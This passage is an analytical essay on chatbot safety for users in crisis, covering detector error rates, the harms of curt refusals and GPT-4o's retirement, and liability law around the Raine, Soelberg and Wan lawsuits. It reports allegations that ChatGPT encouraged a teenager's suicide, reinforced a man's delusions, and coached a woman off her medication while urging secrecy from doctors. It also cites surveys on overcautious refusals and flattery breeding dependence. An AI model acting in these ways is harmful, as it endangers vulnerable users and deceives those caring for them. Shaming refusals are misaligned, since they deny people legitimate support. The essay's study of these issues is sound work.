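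OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. Some people fall into more than one group, so the figures can't be added together. The company counted signs in conversations, not diagnoses, so the figures miss people who hide their plans and may include others, such as a novelist working on a difficult chapter.

These conversations are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These assumed rates are fairly optimistic for a subject this ambiguous.

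| | In the group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 million | 798.8 million |
| Flagged | 1.08 million | 7.99 million |
| Missed or correctly left alone | 0.12 million | 790.8 million |

The detector flags about 9.07 million people, only about 12% of them correctly. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

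Catching more of the people at risk would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. If the detector found all 1.2 million, that share would be 13%. To raise it to half, the developer would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 ordinary users to about one in 740. If false alarms fell at random each week, about 41% of ordinary users would get at least one in a year. But they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses, crime writers and the recently bereaved.

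The same problem affects OpenAI's estimates. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, that would be about 800,000 people, two-thirds of the 1.2 million it reported. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how far it corrected for such errors, so its figure is best treated as rough.

Whether a 12% success rate is tolerable depends on how the chatbot treats the other 88%. If it gently says that the user sounds low and asks whether he is thinking of hurting himself, the question reaches a million people who are in danger and eight million who are not, some of whom will find it irritating. A crisis number at the end of an otherwise useful reply is about as small a burden.

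Asking also works as a second test. A clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed described asking a patient in turn about plans, means and past attempts, and becoming more concerned with each worrying answer. If such questions correctly identified 80% of the flagged people who are really at risk and wrongly identified 5% of the others, they would leave about 864,000 correct flags and 400,000 wrong ones, so about 68% would be right. The chatbot would miss more people, about 336,000 of the 1.2 million at risk, and the calculation assumes that the questions don't repeat the detector's mistakes. But a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject loses a conversation that could have shown who needed more help.

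Stronger measures look much worse. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the nine million flagged users, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time staff. If it contacted the police or a relative based on one flag, it would be wrong about seven times out of eight. It could reserve such measures for the few cases that are still alarming after several questions.

Locking an account is hard to defend at almost any error rate. It would cut off eight million people a week who are not in danger. It would also cut off the million who are, perhaps from the only place where they have talked about it, and a more accurate detector would not prevent that. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence similarly advised clinicians not to use risk scales to decide who gets treatment.

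### When protection does the harm

Even milder measures can hurt people. Thirteen of the 32 chatbot users in Tang and colleagues' survey had experienced refusals while seeking support. In the interviews, one woman said she felt ashamed when the chatbot told her that she was raising something inappropriate. She was also wary of crisis lines because a call might bring the police. When a man mentioned that one drink now makes him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, which he found infantilising. A clinician worried that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

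Ni and Yang call this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and trace it to a safety system that ends an emotional conversation without transition. The name is useful, but their main example is one user's post. Tang and colleagues surveyed users and clinicians, who rated refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave them 3.64 and clinicians gave them 4.07. Both groups thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones. So refusals seem unpleasant at the time and roughly neutral later, even in scenarios drawn mainly from online complaints.

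One user was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same referral is much less useful to someone who can't afford a therapist.

Taking away an AI companion can hurt a user more than refusing a request. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, some of whom felt stigmatised by safety measures intended to protect them. The paper also describes the grief that followed when Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, sorted 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found that grief over discontinued companions was a growing subject.

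The best documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025 and soon restored after protests. Wu (2026) traces what followed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on February 13. Four days later, it also withdrew the version that gave outside developers access to the ChatGPT model.

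Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts, and used a language model to classify them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Others cited its style of conversation, users' rights or the lack of an equivalent. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a smaller analysis, found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the model to a friend.

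Many of these users described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. But the users may still have lost something real, since a person can miss a particular voice even if its replacement scores just as well for empathy.

The posts are good evidence that some people suffered, but they can't show how many, for how long, or whether anyone came to serious harm. The 6,270 accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, though many people who grieved presumably said nothing in public. How much of this harm came from protective measures is also debatable. OpenAI switched emotional conversations to another model for safety, but it gave simpler products and better customisation as reasons for retiring GPT-4o.

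These harms justify leaving out some protective rules, but not most of them. They are a good argument against curt refusals, accusatory warnings and sudden withdrawals, but a much weaker one against having a chatbot ask a distressed person about his safety or training it not to flatter. The grief over GPT-4o is partly an argument for acting sooner, because fewer people would have lost a companion if OpenAI had discouraged attachment from the start.

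Acting sooner would also have deprived some people of the support they got. The woman who told Tang and colleagues about her shame at a refusal is disabled and saves her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a full social calendar: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." A rule that discouraged every kind of attachment would fail her, and her needs differ from those of the lonely man who has stopped calling his friends.

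### Separate rules for minors

OpenAI has tried to avoid part of this dilemma by applying stricter rules to teenagers. Since many users don't give their real age, the company estimates it from how they use ChatGPT.

An age detector with the same assumed error rates as the crisis detector would be right more often when it flags someone, solely because teenagers are more common than users in crisis. If 8% of 800 million users are under 18, it would correctly flag 57.6 million teenagers and wrongly flag 7.4 million adults, so 89% of its flags would be right, compared with 12% for the crisis detector.

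Mistakes about age are also easier to correct. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can prove his age by giving up some privacy, but nobody can document that he isn't suicidal. Altman accepted that loss of privacy in September 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI might ask for identification in some cases or countries. His policy of treating doubtful cases as minors would catch more teenagers, but it would also misclassify more adults than the 7.4 million in this example.

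Age prediction settles much of the argument about consent, but not whether the stricter rules help the teenagers they cover. A chatbot that stops discussing a subject may leave a teenager to deal with it alone, and a teenager who learns that the chatbot might alert his parents may stop confiding in it. A clinician described the same reaction in her own patients, who say they won't tell her anything again after she has had to involve others.

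The system also divides people by age, but turning 18 doesn't make someone in a crisis safer. To identify adults in danger, the developer still has to look for signs of distress, which is error-prone.

### Counting answers and following people

In September 2025, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It planned to reroute sensitive conversations, strengthen protections for teenagers, and let users add trusted contacts.

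By late October, OpenAI estimated that in recent real use, replies that fell short of its guidelines had become 65% less common in conversations about self-harm and suicide and in difficult conversations about other mental health issues, and about 80% less common where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It also estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

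These are improvements by OpenAI's standards, and the clinicians' reviews make them more convincing. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so the standard is uncertain. These figures also measure only what the model wrote, not whether fewer people hurt themselves or more people got help.

Governments have started to write rules on the same basis. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard referrals that protect the company more than the user. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. Referrals are easy to provide and probably do some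 good, so California was reasonable to require them. But the requirement isn't enough on its own, since the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already gave a referral almost every time.

Researchers could find out which rules help by comparing what happens to people under each. With users' permission, a developer could randomly assign those who decline a referral to one of three versions of its chatbot. One would repeat the referral, another would ask what is keeping them from getting help, and a third would keep talking and check on their safety. All three would withhold anything dangerous. Nobody knows which works best, so no group would get a treatment known to be worse.

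The main outcome could be whether people contacted a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust within a month. If 10% did so under one rule and 12% under another, about 4,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT averages that many users in crisis every half hour or so. Deaths are too rare for a trial of this size to compare, but researchers could ask participants about suicidal thoughts and, with consent, check hospital records for self-harm. They would also need to follow up people who stopped using the chatbot, since a rule that drives them away would otherwise look like a success.

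Researchers can test chatbots' effects on mental health in trials. Suhas and colleagues cite a national randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, with 210 participants, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. They also cite a pooled analysis of 18 trials that found short-term benefits but no substantial effect after three months. A study of safety rules should therefore run for more than three months.

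A similar trial could test how to withdraw a model. When a developer next retires one that people are attached to, it could give some users two weeks' notice and others three months with a gradual change of tone, then ask both groups how they are sleeping and who they are talking to. If the second group did better, that would show two weeks was too short, and if not, the developer would have less reason to worry about retiring models quickly.

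## Whether users who harm themselves have misused the product

When a chatbot may have contributed to a user's death, a court may have to decide whether the user's own conduct excuses the company. Under OpenAI's usage policies, a user who got help with suicide from ChatGPT may have misused it. In product-safety law, by contrast, misuse means any use the maker did not intend. The maker must still design for misuse it could reasonably foresee, even when the injured person is the one who misused the product.

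### Allegation and defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and soon began writing to it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents.

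Adam's father, Matthew, said in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* that over about seven months Adam mentioned suicide between 250 and 270 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. The logs cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check the count, and many of ChatGPT's mentions may have been offers of help. But if the count is even roughly right, a filter could have identified the subject of the conversations from these mentions alone.

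In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on suicide in May 2024 and again in February 2025, and had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to launch ahead of Google. They also changed their accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. OpenAI's published rules support these allegations only in part, because the company never lifted its ban on helping users harm themselves.

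In its November answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that if anything did cause it, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI noted that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm and tell them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. It also argued that the family had quoted the logs selectively. According to OpenAI, Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

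The argument about Adam's history is the stronger part of OpenAI's answer. If he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, a jury could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT caused his death. A jury could also conclude that a boy with that history was especially easy to harm, and tort law doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was fragile.

The argument about misuse is weaker. OpenAI can easily show that the use was unauthorised, because its policies forbade it, but would find it much harder to show that the use was unforeseeable. The company had banned self-harm content more than three years before Adam's death, and companies don't write rules against uses they can't imagine. Relying on the ban therefore strengthens the evidence that OpenAI foresaw what happened.

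### What a maker must foresee

General Motors made a similar argument in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), saying it had no duty to design a car that was safe in a collision because nobody buys a car in order to crash it. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that collisions are foreseeable whether or not the maker intends them, so the maker must take reasonable steps to limit the injuries they cause. That duty protects careless drivers as well as their victims.

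California law takes the same approach. A maker is liable if a defective design injures someone who is using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, and misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Ordinary carelessness by the user reduces the damages. If a jury puts a speeding driver's loss at $1 million and finds him 40% responsible, he gets $600,000.

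The Raines would therefore have to show that ChatGPT's design helped cause their son's death. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury could consider whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI's tests from the autumn of 2025 suggest that a safer design was feasible, since the share of acceptable replies on self-harm rose within weeks. Defendants can usually keep evidence of later improvements out of a negligence trial, because courts don't want to discourage repairs. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if the maker was careful.

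OpenAI may avoid strict liability by persuading the court that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. There is precedent in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed negligence claims against social media companies but rejected strict product liability claims. This wouldn't strengthen the misuse defence much, because foreseeability matters in negligence too, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

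Another obstacle for the Raines is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone who contributed earlier. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death, unlike a hospital treating such a patient. OpenAI could argue that its chatbot is closer to the pastors. The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that merely failed to help, but much less convincing if the Raines prove that ChatGPT encouraged Adam.

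### When the same conversations harm two people

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the estate's suit, arguing that it duplicated the state case.

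Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death but not the son's suicide, or the reverse. His ruling was procedural and did not address whether either claim is true.

OpenAI can't accuse Adams of misuse, although it can blame her son for killing her. His estate, however, has to defend his conduct. If his breaking the rules defeated the estate's claim, OpenAI might owe damages for her death and nothing for his, even though both followed from the same conversations. That result would be hard to justify if ChatGPT did reinforce his delusions, because they would have weakened the judgement that makes a person responsible for his actions.

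The misuse defence could also apply to people who never meant to hurt themselves. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medicine over about 25 days and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model, but as of October it had not yet answered in court.

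When Wan died, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited medical advice without a professional's involvement, so she too may have broken the rules. But she was asking about her health, as more than 300 million people do on ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. Calling this misuse would implausibly make misusers of them all. Her parents' lawyers point to the Model Spec, in which users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. This is evidence that OpenAI knew how to write a stricter rule and chose not to, though it doesn't prove that the guidance caused her death.

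### Terms of use, consent and Section 230

If self-harm counts as misuse, terms of use are a strong defence, because the user did something the company told him not to do and is therefore responsible. Product-safety law treats terms more like a warning label. A warning can protect a maker when the danger is hard to remove, but it rarely excuses a design the maker could have made safer at reasonable cost, particularly when few people read the warning. Terms are weaker still against a 16-year-old in California, which generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

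The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and doesn't let a company exclude its liability by contract. Courts may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

The consent and misuse defences conflict, because a developer can't easily argue both that an adult was entitled to the answer he asked for and that he broke the rules by asking. In product-safety law, a user who knowingly accepts a particular danger may get reduced damages or none, but few people know how a chatbot's replies will change over hundreds of conversations. The argument that a user accepted the danger would be strongest against an adult. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. His parents blame GPT-4o for his mental illness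 and his death. His choices couldn't be dismissed as a child's, but OpenAI would still have to answer the claim that its product had impaired his ability to choose.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law of 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law is a natural defence for a company that sees the user, whose prompts produced the conversation, as the source of the harm. But it doesn't protect a company that helped create the information, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. OpenAI could answer that the model only rearranges what other people wrote. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI would fall outside the protection, but the Court didn't decide the question.

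A claim about a product's design may avoid Section 230 altogether. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a car crash at very high speed. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and some users believed the company rewarded them for reaching 100 miles an hour. Snap had warned people not to use the app while driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, but it didn't decide whether Snap was liable. The case closely parallels Raine's, since the parents could sue even though the people who died had probably ignored the company's warning.

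### The duties that public authorities have set

Legislators and attorneys general have mostly avoided asking whether the user broke the rules. They have placed duties on the company and given the user's consent little or no role.

| Measure | Duty on the company | Whether consent is a defence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Maintain a protocol that keeps companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users at risk to crisis services | No such defence in the text |
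| Adam's Law, California, with most duties from July 2027 | Assess risks to children before launch, and take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm, flattery and emotional reliance | The child's consent is no defence; a parent can change only some settings |
| Suits by eight state attorneys general, October 2026 | Avoid false claims that a product is safe, and protect children's data | Mostly irrelevant to a charge of deception; consent matters for data |
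| EU AI Act, Article 5, in force since February 2025 | Do not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's decisions and cause significant harm | No general exception |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Detect extreme emotions and dependence, and intervene | None for adults; guardians must consent to emotional companionship for minors |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It contains no exception for someone who broke the company's terms. The law's duty covers adults as well as children, but a company with a published and working protocol has largely complied.

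Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. This was consistent with fighting the Raines' lawsuit, since a company can accept a new duty without admitting a past breach.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers all three harms that OpenAI's rules took years to address. A company must take reasonable measures to keep its companion chatbot from encouraging a child to harm himself, from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", and from encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. Before launching a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess these risks in writing and take steps to reduce them. The law thus comes close to requiring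 the kind of release evaluation that OpenAI lacked in April 2025, although it sets no score that a chatbot must reach.

By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send push notifications or, in most cases, remember earlier conversations. A parent can change these settings but can't allow the chatbot to flatter the child. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of many of the law's duties.

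On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately but with shared lawyers. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users into depending on it. Alleging deception avoids much of the argument about misuse, because the states don't have to defend any particular user's conduct. Proving deception would also weaken any claim that users had consented, since nobody can accept a risk that the company has hidden.

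The EU's ban applies when a technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The harm can fall on the person manipulated, and the company need not have intended it. A recital, which guides interpretation of the act, exempts lawful medical treatment and gives explicit consent as an example of what makes treatment lawful. But the threshold is high. A chatbot whose flattery led the café investor to lose her savings might have distorted her decision, but the ban would apply only if a regulator also considered the flattery a manipulative or deceptive technique.

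China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American laws by requiring companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. It also required a human to take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user explicitly threatened suicide. Companies can meet these duties only by monitoring their users closely.

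### The objection that everyone will be watched

If a company must answer for foreseeable self-harm, it has a reason to read everyone's conversations and restrict anyone it has doubts about. In California, for example, a company that offers a companion chatbot must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections designed for children. An adult who won't prove their age could therefore face a two-hour daily limit and lose the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

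CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, argued on behalf of a coalition that a bill about children should not create new duties toward adults without making this clear. It also criticised the definition of harm, which at that stage included psychological harm that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable". The final text changed "or" to "and", which excludes many minor upsets. The American Innovators Network, another industry group, objected that the bill would burden startups disproportionately, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

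Newsom had rejected a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, as the California Legislature summarised it. Newsom feared that this would amount to a complete ban for minors, which was a fair concern. Any chatbot that can talk freely can foreseeably go wrong, and the bill would have required harm to be impossible, while product-safety law requires only reasonable care to prevent it.

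The objection is strongest against duties to identify people, such as age checks, alerts to parents and China's assessment of dependence. It is weaker against duties about how the model behaves, because a developer doesn't need to know who its users are to train a model not to flatter them or help them hurt themselves. The misuse defence also involves monitoring. A company that relies on its ban has to explain why it didn't enforce it, and it could have enforced it only by checking users' messages. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI was already doing so, and its moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations went on.

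### The rulings that would settle it

On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raines' case to eleven other suits against OpenAI (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all of their cases, so a ruling on misuse could affect all of them. The proceeding is still growing. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

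The older cases against Character.AI won't resolve this question. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide those claims.

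The coordinating judge could settle part of the dispute before any trial by deciding whether ChatGPT is a product and whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates. If Section 230 does cover it, most of these suits would fail regardless of whether the user misused the product. If it doesn't, OpenAI could still ask the judge to rule that a user who broke the ban on self-harm cannot recover damages. If the judge refused, the ban would be at most one fact for a jury to weigh, and the refusal would bind other California courts only if an appeals court upheld it.

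A jury would then decide how much weight the user's breach deserves. A verdict for the Raines would be a poor guide to cases involving adults, because jurors are likely to forgive a 16-year-old for ignoring the terms. A verdict in Shamblin's case would be more informative, particularly if the jury had to state his share of the responsibility. If jurors found that ChatGPT had helped cause his death but that he was mostly responsible, an adult's conduct would remain a substantial defence even under product-safety law. If they assigned him little or no responsibility, developers would have to plan for the mistakes of suicidal adults, much as carmakers plan for those of careless drivers.
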